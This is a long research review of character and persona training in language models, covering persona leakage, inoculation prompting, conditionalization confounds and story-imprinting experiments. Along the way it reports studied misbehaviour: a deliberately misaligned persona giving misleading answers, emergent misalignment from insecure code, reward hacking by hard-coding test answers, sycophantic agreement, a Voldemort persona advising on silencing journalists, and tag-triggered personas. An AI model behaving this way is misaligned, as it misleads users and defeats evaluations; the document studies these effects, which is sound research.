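Maiya and colleagues compared their method with a system prompt containing the constitution and with activation steering, which pushes the model's internal activity in a chosen direction as it writes. The models answered 500 questions, each followed by one of eight instructions to stop role-playing, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." To measure how much of the persona remained, they used a classifier fine-tuned to identify which of the 11 personas had written a reply. The classifier's F1 score combines the share of a persona's replies that it identifies with the share of its attributions to that persona that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

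Prompted personas often collapsed into the generic assistant. Steering did much better on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. Fine-tuning had the highest average score, and the full method did better than DPO alone. Lambert (2025), a co-author of the study, adds in *Opening the black box of character training* that models like Qwen have a more rigid personality, which is harder to edit out than that of Llama or Gemma. He also says that a character is easy to imprint and that the hard part is making data that matches one's intentions.

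In another test, the original, untrained model gave the first answer, and the trained model then had to respond to the prompt "Tell me more" with that example of the old style in its context. The table gives the classifier's scores for these responses. It also shows how often, in a separate comparison, a judge model found the fully trained model's replies more coherent than those produced by prompting or steering.

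| Model | F1 on continuations, DPO only | F1 on continuations, full training | Judged more coherent than prompting | Judged more coherent than steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 | 89.2% | 78.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 93.4% | 94.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 | 56.5% | 82.1% |

The self-written text made a clear difference on all three models. The advantage in coherence over prompting is less general, because Gemma's 56.5% is only about one standard error (6.2 points) above the 50% expected by chance.

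Resistance to these instructions is desirable only if the persona is meant to be permanent. One of the eight instructions asks the model to respond "in the style of a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant". A model prompted to play a pirate is doing what the user asked if it complies. A developer who wants a pirate only on request would want the model to drop the persona when given this instruction.

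### The same models writing emails

A replication in May 2026 tested the trained models outside the chat format. Ten of the personas (all but the misaligned one) first answered 300 ordinary questions, and the classifier's macro-F1, which gives each persona equal weight, was 0.94 on Llama, 0.86 on Qwen and 0.91 on Gemma. Guessing among 11 personas would score about 0.09. The same models then worked as agents, with a long system prompt listing their tools. A user set a task, and the model issued tool calls until it sent an email. On the text of those emails, the classifier's scores fell to between 0.29 and 0.55.

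Some of the persona carried over to the models' emails. Without character training, the emails scored at about chance. DPO alone raised the scores to between 0.18 and 0.26, and the full method raised them further for every model.

One explanation is that training tied part of each persona to the form of a chat turn. If so, the chat format of the training data confined the persona unintentionally and without unusual wording. But the test changed several things at once. Emails have their own conventions, and a model writing on a user's behalf has reason to tone down its quirks. The classifier was also trained only on chat replies, so it may have missed signs of a persona that a person would notice. One reader suggested asking for emails in an ordinary chat, which would separate the effect of the genre from that of the agent set-up.

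The replication's match with the original results is also weaker than it appears, because the published scores it used for comparison (0.95, 0.86 and 0.95) come from the "Tell me more" test, whereas the replication scored first replies.

The drop was uneven across personas. If distinctive wording made a persona more robust, the poet should have kept more of its character than the loving assistant, but the averages can't show whether it did. Even a higher score for the poet would be hard to interpret, because the classifier could identify the poet more easily even if both personas had persisted equally well. A single metaphor in an email about a late delivery is enough to identify the poet, while a kind email from the loving persona looks like any polite email.

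A small replication in chat, *Teaching AI to Embody Characters*, does give scores for each character. It rated five of them for alignment with their intended character before and after training:

| Character | Gain | Score after training | Score before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counsellor | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Sarcastic character | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Humorist | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Skeptic | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
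| Scientist | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.64 |

All five personas' final scores were within 0.03 of each other, so the size of each gain mostly reflects where the character started. The replication concludes that "harder" personas such as sarcasm and humour improved most, but the counsellor, whose language is probably closer to an ordinary assistant's, improved just as much. Distinctive language made no visible difference to how well the models learned their characters, and these scores don't measure leakage.

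### Whether training changes values or only style

A classifier that recognises the poet persona detects its writing style, but the model could write in metaphors and still give the same advice as before.

In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, Brennan and Cheong (2026) prompted one model to play 17 characters, keeping the tools and memory the same and varying only the written description. All the characters correctly answered questions that had checkable answers. Two of them, one skeptical and one warm and earnest, also responded to two requests for advice, about a friend's weak novel and a colleague who takes credit for the user's work. These two sounded very different, but 8 of the 14 points of advice they gave between them came from both.

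Four of the other six came only from the skeptic, including advice to document evidence before going to a manager. That suits a character described as wary of exploitation, so the description influenced the substance a little. Two questions are a very small sample, but a classifier trained on voice would probably have separated these two characters almost perfectly without detecting how much of their advice was the same.

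Character training can change more than a model's voice. The misaligned persona lowered Llama's MMLU score from 67.4% to 53.9% and its TruthfulQA score from 45.9% to 34.1%. A change of style is unlikely to explain these drops, because both tests are multiple-choice and the persona's constitution calls for plausible but misleading answers. The loving persona lowered Llama's MMLU score by about two points. On Qwen, the misaligned persona lowered the TruthfulQA score from 54.7% to 35.6% but left the MMLU score almost unchanged.

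Maiya and colleagues also measured which traits a model favours. They gave the model two one-word traits in a system prompt, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which. A judge model inferred the choice from the reply, and the researchers used 25,000 such judgments to rank about 150 traits. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. Training also made the models less likely to choose traits opposed to the persona, even though the constitutions mostly describe desired traits.

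This suggests that the models learned something broader than the constitution's phrases. But many of the 150 traits are ways of talking, and the paper acknowledges that using models to judge other models may introduce bias and circularity.

*Context Awareness* tested whether the characters persist through further training by fine-tuning the 11 personas on corrupted data meant to cause emergent misalignment. On Qwen, every persona gave fewer critically misaligned answers than the baseline, and on Llama most personas were strongly protective. Even the humorous, poetic and mathematical personas helped on Qwen, although they have nothing to do with safety. Perhaps any well-established character is harder to train away, or the protection could come from the training procedure regardless of the character.

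### The disagreement about depth

Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Personascope*, reached a more favourable view of prompting. They scored personas on two scales, depth and value drift. Depth is how firmly the model presents itself as the persona, including when asked to step out of character. Value drift mostly measures how much the persona weakens refusals and produces misaligned answers. GPT-4.1 judged the responses to a panel of 30 test items.

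Researchers gave GPT-4.1 the personas of Voldemort and Stalin using examples in the prompt, a two-sentence system prompt, or fine-tuning. The system prompt matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on every measure of depth, though fine-tuning scored higher on a few measures of value drift. Every version of Voldemort gave the right name when asked, but they behaved differently. When asked how a leader can silence critical journalists, the version built from examples refused, while the system-prompted and fine-tuned versions gave advice.

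A commenter doubted the result because Maiya and colleagues had found a large gap between prompting and training under adversarial prompts. The commenter wondered whether the findings differed because a 70-billion-parameter model follows system prompts much better than an 8-billion-parameter one.

Scale is a plausible explanation, but neither experiment tests it. The experiments also used different measures. Maiya and colleagues asked models to speak neutrally and checked whether the voice remained, while Berczi and colleagues' depth score depends mainly on whether the model still claims to be the character, so a model could pass one test and fail the other. The personas differ as well. A sarcastic assistant is still an assistant and can follow an instruction to answer normally by changing only its tone, whereas Voldemort has a separate name and life story. Running the eight instructions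 on a prompted 70-billion-parameter model, with the same personas and classifier, would do much to settle the question.

The claim for prompting also rests on limited evidence. Berczi and colleagues make it for "permissive" models (GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B), but they fine-tuned only GPT-4.1, and only for two personas. A better fine-tuning method might have instilled the personas more deeply. Prompting was also much weaker on Claude Haiku 4.5, which reached a depth of 0.35 under a system prompt, compared with 0.96 for Llama. Small changes to the test questions also affected the results. Replacing a leading question with an open one cut one score from 0.80 to 0.

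Their results show that a striking voice can come with or without a change in behaviour. Spiral, a persona that a short seed prompt brings out in GPT-4o, scored 0.81 for depth and still refused all 40 harmful requests. The prompted Voldemort also had an unmistakable voice, but its harmful values affected its behaviour. The value-drift scale mainly measures harm, so it would not detect a harmless change of values, for instance in the Marie Curie persona, which scored high for depth and near zero for drift.

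Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of Voldemort only when the prompt contained a pair of start and end tags. Without the tags, the model answered as the usual AI assistant. Ordinary fine-tuning made Voldemort the default and produced a deeper persona than the tagged version had. The tags have nothing to do with how Voldemort talks, so distinctive language isn't necessary for this kind of separation.

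### Trait adapters and their side effects

A persona combines many traits, and *Persona Cartography* (2026) trains them one at a time. Its low-rank adapters each raise or lower one of the "Big Five" personality traits from human psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The training follows Maiya and colleagues' recipe with one main change. The teacher model writes both the chosen and the rejected replies, so differences between teacher and student don't affect the comparison. This gave a cleaner effect on the intended trait.

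An adapter's strength is adjustable, and several adapters can be added together:

W = W₀ + s₁ · B₁A₁ + s₂ · B₂A₂

Here s₁ and s₂ set the strength of each adapter, and a negative value reverses it. On Gemma 3 27B, whose responses become increasingly frustrated when it is given impossible problems, reversing an adapter trained to amplify neuroticism had a similar effect to using one trained to suppress it. On Llama 3.1 8B, combining an adapter that lowers conscientiousness with one that raises extraversion produced roughly both effects, but changes in the other three traits were harder to predict. With five adapters active, general knowledge scores became more likely to fall once the combined strength passed about 2.

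The adapter's effect also stayed steady over 15-turn conversations with Llama 3.1 8B. With a system prompt, openness fell at first but then drifted back to its usual level. The comparison used only 20 conversations per setting and didn't match the two methods for initial strength. The result agrees with Maiya and colleagues' finding, but it comes from a model of the same size, so it leaves open the commenter's question about scale.

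Each of the ten adapters shifted its target trait more than the other traits, but none changed only that trait. Some of the side effects affected safety. For example, lowering agreeableness made Llama more likely to carry out harmful requests.

Other side effects came from the training procedure. A control adapter, whose constitution instructed the model not to vary on any of the five traits, changed how often Llama apologised when a user wrongly corrected it. The change was almost as large as the one from the agreeableness amplifier. A separate pair of adapters targeted "initiative", a trait identified from the model's own conversations. Both reduced the model's caution about what it knows, although one was meant to raise initiative and the other to lower it.

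An experiment that trained one model to play a pirate and another to play a tax adviser would have the same problem. If the default assistant became more apologetic in both models, their shared training procedure might be the cause. Researchers could estimate the procedure's effect by training a third model in the same way on a neutral character, then subtract that effect before calling the remaining change leakage.

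## Experiments that change the prompt used in training

Researchers can test what confines a trait to one persona by keeping the training replies fixed and changing only the prompt before them. Most such experiments come from research on inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt requests an unwanted trait and the developer later omits the request. Tan and colleagues developed the method separately from Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, and both groups published it in October 2025 under the main title *Inoculation Prompting*.

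These researchers usually want one trait to appear only with the training prompt and another to appear with other prompts too. Someone training a model to play a pirate captain would want every trait to be limited to the training prompt. Both need to measure how much a trait learned with one prompt appears with another.

### Two traits in every reply

Tan and colleagues took short word problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths questions, and had GPT-4o rewrite the worked answers in Spanish and in capital letters. A judge model checked the rewritten answers for correctness. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the results and tested it on 100 prompts from UltraChat, a collection of general conversations. Without an added prompt, the model learned both traits and used them far beyond maths.

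Adding "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts changed this. When tested without that sentence, the model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. Training with "You always capitalize your responses" instead produced a model that answered in Spanish and never in capitals. The two traits always appeared together in the training replies, so the prompt alone determined which one carried over to testing.

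Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 2,000 examples. The table gives the share of replies under each of two test prompts that showed exactly one of the two traits. A control model trained with "You are a helpful assistant" learned both traits together, so it scored near zero in every column.

| Request in the training prompt | English in capitals, usual test prompt | Spanish without capitals, usual test prompt | English in capitals, "Be concise" added | Spanish without capitals, "Be concise" added |
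|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| Spanish | 35% | 4% | 75% | 0% |
| Capitals | 0% | 100% | 0% | 96% |

Requesting capitals separated the traits almost perfectly. Requesting Spanish worked much less well, and 61% of the replies under the usual test prompt showed either both traits or neither. Adding two words to the test prompt more than doubled the success rate. On GPT-4.1, the request for Spanish also made the model worse at learning capitals, for unclear reasons, according to the paper. A researcher comparing a pirate with an adviser under a single default prompt could easily mistake a quirk like this for a difference between the personas.

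In a second experiment, half the training replies were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When the Spanish examples had a system prompt asking for Spanish and the French examples had no system prompt, the model reliably answered in French. This setup is closer to training a persona alongside the default assistant. But the French examples also served as a contrast, so the result doesn't show what effect the prompt would have had without them.

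### Relevant and irrelevant prompts

The prompts in these experiments name the trait, whereas a role prompt may not mention it. Tan and colleagues tested how much the prompt's content matters by training GPT-4.1 with different prompts on insecure code, which tends to cause emergent misalignment. Two prompts greatly reduced the misalignment. One described the model as a malicious, evil assistant, and the other described its code as often having "a subtle error of some sort". A placebo prompt with almost the same wording as the second, but no mention of an error, did not reduce the misalignment, and neither did a meaningless string of symbols.

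In a second version of the Alice and Bob experiment, a name alone did not keep the personas separate unless the model had already learned to associate the names with different languages. The first round of training taught Qwen to answer in German as Alice and in Spanish as Bob. The second round used only German replies. If those replies followed "You are a helpful assistant", Bob began to speak German too. If they followed "You are Alice", Bob continued to speak Spanish. Without the first round, training on German replies under Alice's name made Bob speak German.

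This was a demanding test of a named persona, because the prompts for Alice and Bob differ by one word and a Bob who has never learned Spanish has no competing habit. Still, the name alone did not confine the language to one persona. Even an association learned in the first round was unreliable. In the version with Spanish and capitals, Bob's name worked about as well as a direct request for Spanish, but Alice's name was clearly weaker than a direct request for capitals.

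Wichers and colleagues included irrelevant prompts in four other tasks. When they trained models on code that passed a visible test by hard-coding its answer, instructions such as "Do not write any code in C#" gave much less protection than instructions to write hard-coded solutions. The prompt "Answer in English" did little to stop a model from learning to agree with users' wrong answers. In a task about restaurant reviews, a prompt about shoe size was much less effective than one that described the false pattern in the data.

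One of Tan and colleagues' preliminary results fits this picture less well. They told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write roughly 30,000 lists of random numbers. A model trained on those lists named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, compared with about 10% before training. A training prompt about hating owls prevented the increase, but one about loving birds did not. The word "owl" seems to have mattered more than the attitude towards owls, so a prompt's vocabulary can have its own effect. However, "owl" was closely tied to the trait, whereas "ye" and "arr" have no obvious connection with flattery.

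### Whether prior elicitation predicts the effect

Wichers and colleagues proposed choosing the candidate prompt that most strongly brings out the unwanted behaviour before training. They tested this rule by correlating how strongly each prompt brought out the behaviour with how well it worked in training.

| Task | Model | Unwanted behaviour | Prompts compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
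| Coding | Mixtral Instruct | Hard-coding the answer to a visible test | 10 | 0.57 |
| Maths | Gemma 2B Instruct | Agreeing with a wrong answer | 21 | 0.57 |
| Replies on Reddit | Qwen 2 7B base | Harassment | 9 | 0.69 |
| Restaurant reviews | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Scoring reviews higher for mentioning ambience | 9 | 0.90 |
| Coding | Qwen 2 7B base | Hard-coding the answer to a visible test | – | None, because no inoculation prompt elicited the behaviour |

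The relationship is real but loose. If there were no relationship, ten prompts would give a correlation at least as strong as 0.57 in about one in twelve experiments. The comparisons also include neutral and irrelevant prompts, so part of each correlation may reflect the gap between relevant and irrelevant prompts rather than differences in strength among the relevant ones. In the maths task, every prompt that failed to increase agreement before training also failed to protect, but three prompts that increased it a lot protected poorly.

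The last row of the table is a more serious exception. None of the inoculation prompts made the Qwen base model hard-code answers before training, probably because a base model does not follow instructions well, yet all of them reduced hard-coding when used in training. The model may have learned what the prompt meant early in training, so that the prompt could then account for the rest of the data. Measuring flattery under each role prompt before training is still a useful check, but a prompt that scores zero could have a similar effect in training.

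Small changes of wording also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected well in the maths task, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. Training prompts that asked the model to praise the user reduced its praise but not its agreement with wrong answers. A pirate role prompt that elicits compliments may therefore help confine compliments to the persona without stopping the pirate's habit of agreeing with everyone from spreading.

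### How much carries over to the neutral prompt

Wichers and colleagues also wrote down a simple model of the method. Suppose training brings a trait to the level shown in the data, whatever prompt comes before the replies. Then

change under the neutral prompt = k · (level in the data − level the training prompt elicits beforehand)

This equation has the same form as the vector model's equation for the default assistant, with k in place of the similarity c. The factor k is the change under the neutral prompt (leakage, L) divided by the change under the training prompt (gain, G). Since k = L/G, the specificity index S equals 1 − k.

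The paper estimated k by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini on replies with two traits, such as playfulness and brevity, using training prompts that asked for only one of them ("Write a playful response"). A judge scored eight traits in each of four combinations of data and prompt, giving 32 estimates. The estimates were consistently close to 1, though a little lower when the change was large.

Almost everything the model learned under the training prompt therefore carried over to the neutral prompt, and S was near zero. The method could still work well because, as in the vector model, a prompt that already elicits a trait leaves little of that trait to learn.

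These results favour prior elicitation over distance between prompts as the explanation for inoculation, at least for short requests. They are weaker evidence about a role prompt written in thick dialect, which differs much more from a neutral prompt than "Write a playful response" does and could have a lower k.

A request can also affect traits it does not name. Asking for brevity barely affected playfulness, but asking for playfulness in data that also showed empathy prevented the model from learning empathy. Wichers and colleagues explain that playful replies tend to be empathetic, so the request had already elicited some of both. A role prompt for a hearty, generous captain might likewise limit the spread of several traits it does not name.

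### Confinement by a repeated sentence

On this account, an irrelevant prompt should have no effect because it does not elicit the trait. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* challenged this prediction by replicating seven set-ups from the two papers with irrelevant prompts added. These included short personas and facts such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise". A separate check confirmed that the irrelevant prompts did not elicit the traits before training.

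The table gives the paper's own ratings. The second column of ratings is for ordinary inoculation prompts, which use the same text in every example. The third is for thousands of rewordings of those prompts or, for small datasets, rewordings used at most twice each.

| Set-up | Irrelevant prompts suppressed a trait | Fixed inoculation prompts also suppressed the wanted trait | Rewording restored some of the wanted trait |
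|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capitals | No, the traits spread more | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Reward hacking (gaming the stated criteria) | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Coding with hard-coded answers | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
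| Toxic, persuasive replies on Reddit | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |

The style pairs provide the clearest evidence that repetition can matter. With about 10,000 training examples, irrelevant prompts partly or fully suppressed some traits when the researchers tested the model with a neutral instruction. Both traits disappeared when they tested it with no instruction. The suppression grew stronger with more data, as one would expect if the model needed repetition to learn the link between the prompt and the traits.

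The evidence from personas is patchier. In training on bad medical advice, a chess-player persona partly suppressed emergent misalignment without reducing the bad advice itself, a result the paper leaves unexplained. The perfume designer's prompt, which gives only her name, trade and city, was one of the irrelevant prompts in the reward-hacking set-up. These prompts had a moderate effect as a group, but the paper's rating doesn't show how much her prompt contributed. In the similar experiment on insecure code, the paper reports a significant reduction for one irrelevant prompt.

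In a discussion below the paper, a reader asked why irrelevant prompts would reduce general misalignment so much more than the bad advice in the training data. One possible explanation, given in reply, is that a fixed prompt might confine traits that appear only as a by-product of training, such as general misalignment, before it confines traits present in the training replies, such as bad advice. The researchers also scored bad advice on the training questions, where a model is most likely to repeat what it learned. But the by-product explanation can't account for the style pairs, where irrelevant prompts suppressed traits that were present in the replies.

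It also does not cover the opposite result for Spanish and capitals. The wider spread appeared only in general conversation. On new maths problems, the model showed both traits almost all the time anyway. This agrees with the finding that Alice's name did not confine German. In both experiments, a small Qwen model learned a language from maths answers, and a bland fixed prompt did not stop the language from spreading. It is hard to predict which of these patterns would apply to a pirate persona trained on flattery.

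### What rewording reveals

If a model has learned to associate a trait with the exact wording of a prompt, varying the wording during training should weaken the association. For two pairs of traits (French and capitals, and poetic and sceptical styles), a single inoculation prompt suppressed the wanted trait almost completely. Using thousands of rewordings of the prompt restored the wanted trait, while the unwanted one stayed low.

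In most other set-ups, rewording the prompt also brought back the unwanted trait. It eliminated the reduction in misalignment on insecure code and most of the reduction on reward hacking. Much of the original protection may have come from the repeated text. Alternatively, varied wording may slow the model's learning of what the prompts have in common, which would weaken genuine inoculation too. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* does not establish which explanation is right or whether a better set of rewordings would have worked.

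The repeated pattern can be an ordinary sentence. When a model was trained on insecure code with Qwen's standard system prompt and tested with "You are a helpful assistant", it showed less misalignment than when the same prompt was used for both. The paper adds that training with varied system prompts can still leave the behavior partly confined if the test has no system prompt, because the markers around the system message were present throughout training. A role prompt for either a pirate or an adviser would include all of these cues.

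A prompt can also produce misleadingly good results by asking for exactly what the replies contain. The loss then has little room to fall, so the model hardly learns anything, wanted or unwanted. The paper suggests this may have happened with several inoculation prompts, including one that requested harmful medical advice. A role prompt that described a captain who flatters everyone could show low leakage for the same reason.

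These experiments used small models and one training run for each plotted point, and many of the paired traits were correlated. The replications of the coding and Reddit tasks also did not match the original baselines. The paper argues that fixed text accounts for part of the effect of inoculation prompting, with the share varying between set-ups, and that genuine inoculation accounts for most of it when the method succeeds. That is a reasonable reading of mixed evidence. Tan and colleagues' placebo gave no protection on GPT-4.1, and arbitrary prompts left nearly all of the evil behaviour in place in the experiments by Grant and colleagues.

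### Adding the prompt to part of the data

A prompt that covers every example can suppress wanted traits along with unwanted ones. An experiment from April 2026 tried selective inoculation, which adds the prompt only where the unwanted trait appears. The training replies for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were all in capitals, and half of them were also evil. Telling the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant suppressed the evil behaviour whether the prompt covered all the examples or only the evil half, but the selective version kept more of the capitals. When the wanted trait was citing sources, the choice made almost no difference. (Stratified inoculation, a later variant, varies the prompts as well.)

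Selective inoculation closely resembles persona training with contrast examples. Half of the training examples show evil behaviour under a role prompt, and the other half show ordinary behaviour under Qwen's default prompt. To test whether the role prompt's content mattered, the experiment replaced that prompt with a sentence about bananas being berries.

The banana sentence also appeared to suppress the evil behaviour under Qwen's default prompt, but its effect weakened under "You are a helpful assistant", a prompt not used in training. The real inoculation prompt suppressed the behaviour under both, although the model used fewer capitals under the second. Contrast examples could explain why the banana sentence's effect weakened, because they had protected only the exact default prompt used in training. But the effect also weakened when every training example included the banana sentence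 and the default prompt never appeared, so contrast examples cannot fully explain it.

This control covered one mixture of traits, with one training run per condition and 20 test questions per trait. Even so, it shows how a study could overstate specificity. Testing only with Qwen's default prompt would have made an irrelevant sentence look like a good way to confine a trait.

### Prompts that widen a trait

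The training prompt can also make a trait spread further. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which the assistant answered a factual question, rightly or wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. The trained model became much more honest in very different tasks. When it was instructed to pursue an aim and conceal it, its answers under questioning identified the presence of that aim with an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0 for the original model.

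Most of this honesty disappeared when the model trained only on the admissions, with the wrong answers supplied as context. Adding the system prompt "You must generate a false answer to the user's question" to the examples with wrong answers restored some of the honesty. Li and colleagues suggest that producing false answers makes the model less inclined to admit errors, so training on admissions has to change the model more. This is inoculation in reverse, as in the vector model's example of a role prompt that discourages flattery.

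The paper also tests three system prompts that frame the admissions differently. The first describes a persona, "an assistant who values honesty above all else". The second gives a rule to admit mistakes in factual answers when the user asks. The third tells the assistant to always defend its first answer. The elicitation account predicts that the rule would narrow what the model learns, because it requests the same behaviour that appears in the data. The persona's effect is harder to predict. It may also elicit admissions, but the prompt may lead the model to treat them as signs of a generally honest character, which could make the honesty spread further.

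Even a clear difference in results between the persona and the rule would not show that describing a character caused it, because the prompts also differ in other ways. The persona prompt has four sentences and the rule has one. The persona prompt also tells the model to be truthful when truthfulness "conflicts with your other objectives", a situation close to the one in the tests.

### Controls for a test of distinctive language

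The prompt "You are Bob" worked once the model had learned what Bob does, and a plain chess-player prompt partly confined misalignment. Neither prompt used distinctive language, and neither did the tags that confined the Voldemort persona. The experiments did not test whether distinctive language helps, because none compared an ordinary and a distinctive description of the same character.

A comparison of dialect and plain English prompts would need to control for repetition. Suppose one model trains with a fixed description of Captain Blacktooth in dialect, and another with a fixed description of him in plain English. If both confine flattery to the persona equally well, the cause may be the repeated text or the character. Training a third model with an equally repetitive prompt about a perfume designer would help distinguish the two. Further models could train with many rewordings of each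 description of the captain. If flattery stays confined with the reworded dialect descriptions but not with the reworded plain English ones, the dialect itself is probably contributing.

The prompts would also need to elicit about the same amount of flattery before training. The experience with Qwen's base model suggests repeating that measurement early in training, because a prompt may by then elicit a trait that it did not elicit at first.

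The test should use several default prompts, including some that never appeared in training, and several training runs per condition. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, adding "Be concise" to the test prompt changed the result by 40 percentage points, and an unusual dialect may well have a smaller effect.

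## Experiments that change which character has the trait

The experiments on training prompts kept the replies fixed and changed what came before them. Other experiments keep the trait fixed and change which character has it. *Story Imprinting* (September 2026) did this by training models to write short stories about people with odd habits, then checking which characters' habits appeared in ordinary conversations with the assistant.

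### Helpful characters and their rivals

The main experiment trained Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model, on 8,000 stories, each paired with a user's request for it. Half the stories featured a friendly, competent helper, and the other half featured a rival character. In half the stories of each kind, the other person in the conversation forbade something ("absolutely don't do X"), and the character then worked facts about an animal into every reply. The helper might talk about bees and the rival about crows. The user's request never mentioned this habit. A second set of stories swapped the animals, so a general preference for bees could not determine the result.

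In the test, another model played a user who wanted help with everyday matters, such as planning a barbecue or choosing bathroom tiles. After two turns, the user forbade something. A judge model then scored how persistently the assistant brought up bees and crows. The researchers left out replies that had turned into stories.

The assistant took up the helpful character's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. When a polite help-seeker replaced the dismissive character, the assistant took up the helpful character's habit in about 30% and the help-seeker's in about 20%. The helpful character had the stronger influence in all five pairs. The researchers call this the affinity effect, meaning that a persona takes up traits more from characters that resemble it.

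| Rival character | Manner | Conduct | Helpful character's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissive | Curt and resentful | Never answers the question | Largest (about 50% to 10%) |
| Sarcastic | Eye-rolling, with biting asides | Gives correct, useful advice | In between |
| Saboteur | Confident and expert | Gives harmful advice | In between |
| Peer | Talks as an equal | Works through the problem and asks questions | In between |
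| Help-seeker | Polite and direct | Asks for help | Smallest (about 30% to 20%) |

The sarcastic character and the saboteur come closest to separating wording from disposition. The sarcastic character gives sound advice in a different voice. The saboteur sounds like a good assistant and is recognizable only by its harmful advice. Both had less influence than the helpful character. This suggests that a distinctive manner can reduce uptake, but harmful advice in ordinary language can too, which counts against the idea that unusual language is necessary. Both comparisons are imperfect, because generated characters can also differ in ways the researchers did not intend.

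The 10% figure doesn't show how much the assistant would learn from a dismissive character alone. The training data always included a helpful character with a competing habit for the same trigger, and that character's examples provided a contrast. Without them, the dismissive character's habit might have spread much further.

In one replication, the traits were ways of speaking. After an insult, one character switched to pirate speech and the other to Shakespearean English, and the assistant adopted the helpful character's way of speaking more often than the other's. Pirate speech was the trait here and not the persona, but the result shows that a dialect can spread to the default assistant when an otherwise ordinary helper uses it.

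The affinity effect also appeared in GPT-4.1 and in tests where the user's first message contained the trigger, though both gave lower rates.

### Bringing out the rival's habit

The models had learned both habits, and a role prompt could change which one appeared. With the prompt "You speak in a highly sarcastic, eye rolling style," which contains nothing about animals, the model produced the sarcastic character's habit more often than the helpful character's. A prompt for a dismissive persona also reversed the pattern, even in models trained on a sarcastic rival and never on a dismissive one.

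Role prompts for the saboteur and the peer had weaker effects and mostly just suppressed the helpful character's habit. These two characters sound more like an ordinary assistant than the sarcastic and dismissive ones do, so this fits the claim that a distinctive manner keeps personas separate. But four prompts are too few to establish a pattern, and the saboteur prompt asks for harmful advice, which the model may resist for reasons unrelated to the character's manner.

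The effect does not require a model that developers have already trained to be an assistant. The researchers repeated the experiment on DeepSeek-V3.1 Base and, after training, used sample dialogues to introduce either the helpful, honest assistant from Askell and colleagues' prompt or Fred, an irritable friend who would rather be watching television. In all five pairs, the assistant took up the helpful character's habit more than the other character's. Fred took up more from the dismissive and sarcastic characters than from the helpful one, but more from the helpful one than from the peer or the help-seeker.

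### Adding features one at a time

In a further experiment, the rival was sarcastic, put a numbered list in every reply and ended every reply with a sentence in French. Its advice was as helpful as the ordinary helper's. After training, the researchers tested the same models under role prompts that added these three distinctive features one at a time, in two different orders.

With no role prompt, the models mostly showed the ordinary helper's habit. As the prompts added features, that habit became rarer and the distinctive character's habit mostly became more common. With two features, the distinctive character's habit dominated, and with all three, the ordinary helper's habit had almost disappeared. The pattern appeared in both orders.

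French endings and numbered lists are purely matters of form, but sarcasm is also partly an attitude towards the person asking. One of the two-feature prompts asked for lists and a French ending but told the model to stay polite and avoid sarcasm. Under that prompt, the distinctive character's habit already outweighed the ordinary helper's. Two features of form were therefore enough to bring out a habit the model had learned from a particular character, even though the prompt didn't ask for a different disposition.

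This is the closest these experiments come to testing distinctive manner and specificity, but it tests only part of the claim. The researchers varied the persona at test time and kept the training character the same, whereas the claim about pirates concerns the training character. Testing it would require training separate models on rival characters with zero, one, two or three distinctive features, then comparing how often each rival's habit appeared in the default assistant.

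The model may also have responded directly to the form of the replies rather than to any general picture of the character. By the time the user forbade something, the conversation already contained two replies with lists and French endings, as the stories did. The first step in each order is also hard to interpret, because a prompt that asked for one feature explicitly ruled out the other two, while the condition without a prompt left all three open.

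### University names

Some resemblances don't show in the assistant's replies. The researchers generated stories in which the helper owned a university mug or sweatshirt, with a placeholder for the university's name. They then filled in either an elite university, such as Yale or Cambridge, or a less prestigious one, such as Wichita State. When the other person said they were confused, the helper began to mention otters in some stories and octopuses in others. Two data sets contained the same stories and differed only in which animal went with which kind of university.

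After training on these stories, GPT-4.1 showed the elite helpers' habit in 49.6% of conversations and the other helpers' habit in 21.7%. This is the best-controlled comparison in *Story Imprinting*, because the placeholder kept every other word the same. Sarcasm and helpfulness affect every line a character speaks, so the researchers couldn't vary them this way.

The elite helpers led in all three pairs of animals, with both long and short narration, but their lead ranged from 3 to 28 percentage points. The longer narration mentioned the university more often, yet it increased the lead for one pair and reduced it for the other two.

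A replication on Kimi-K2.6 gave 44.7% against 13.0% at one learning rate. At five times that rate and with larger batches, it gave 26.5% against 23.3%, no clear difference. The bees-and-crows experiment used those settings on the same model, and the gaps were still large. Heavier training may therefore blur a subtle resemblance before a difference in disposition, although the two experiments also used different stories and triggers.

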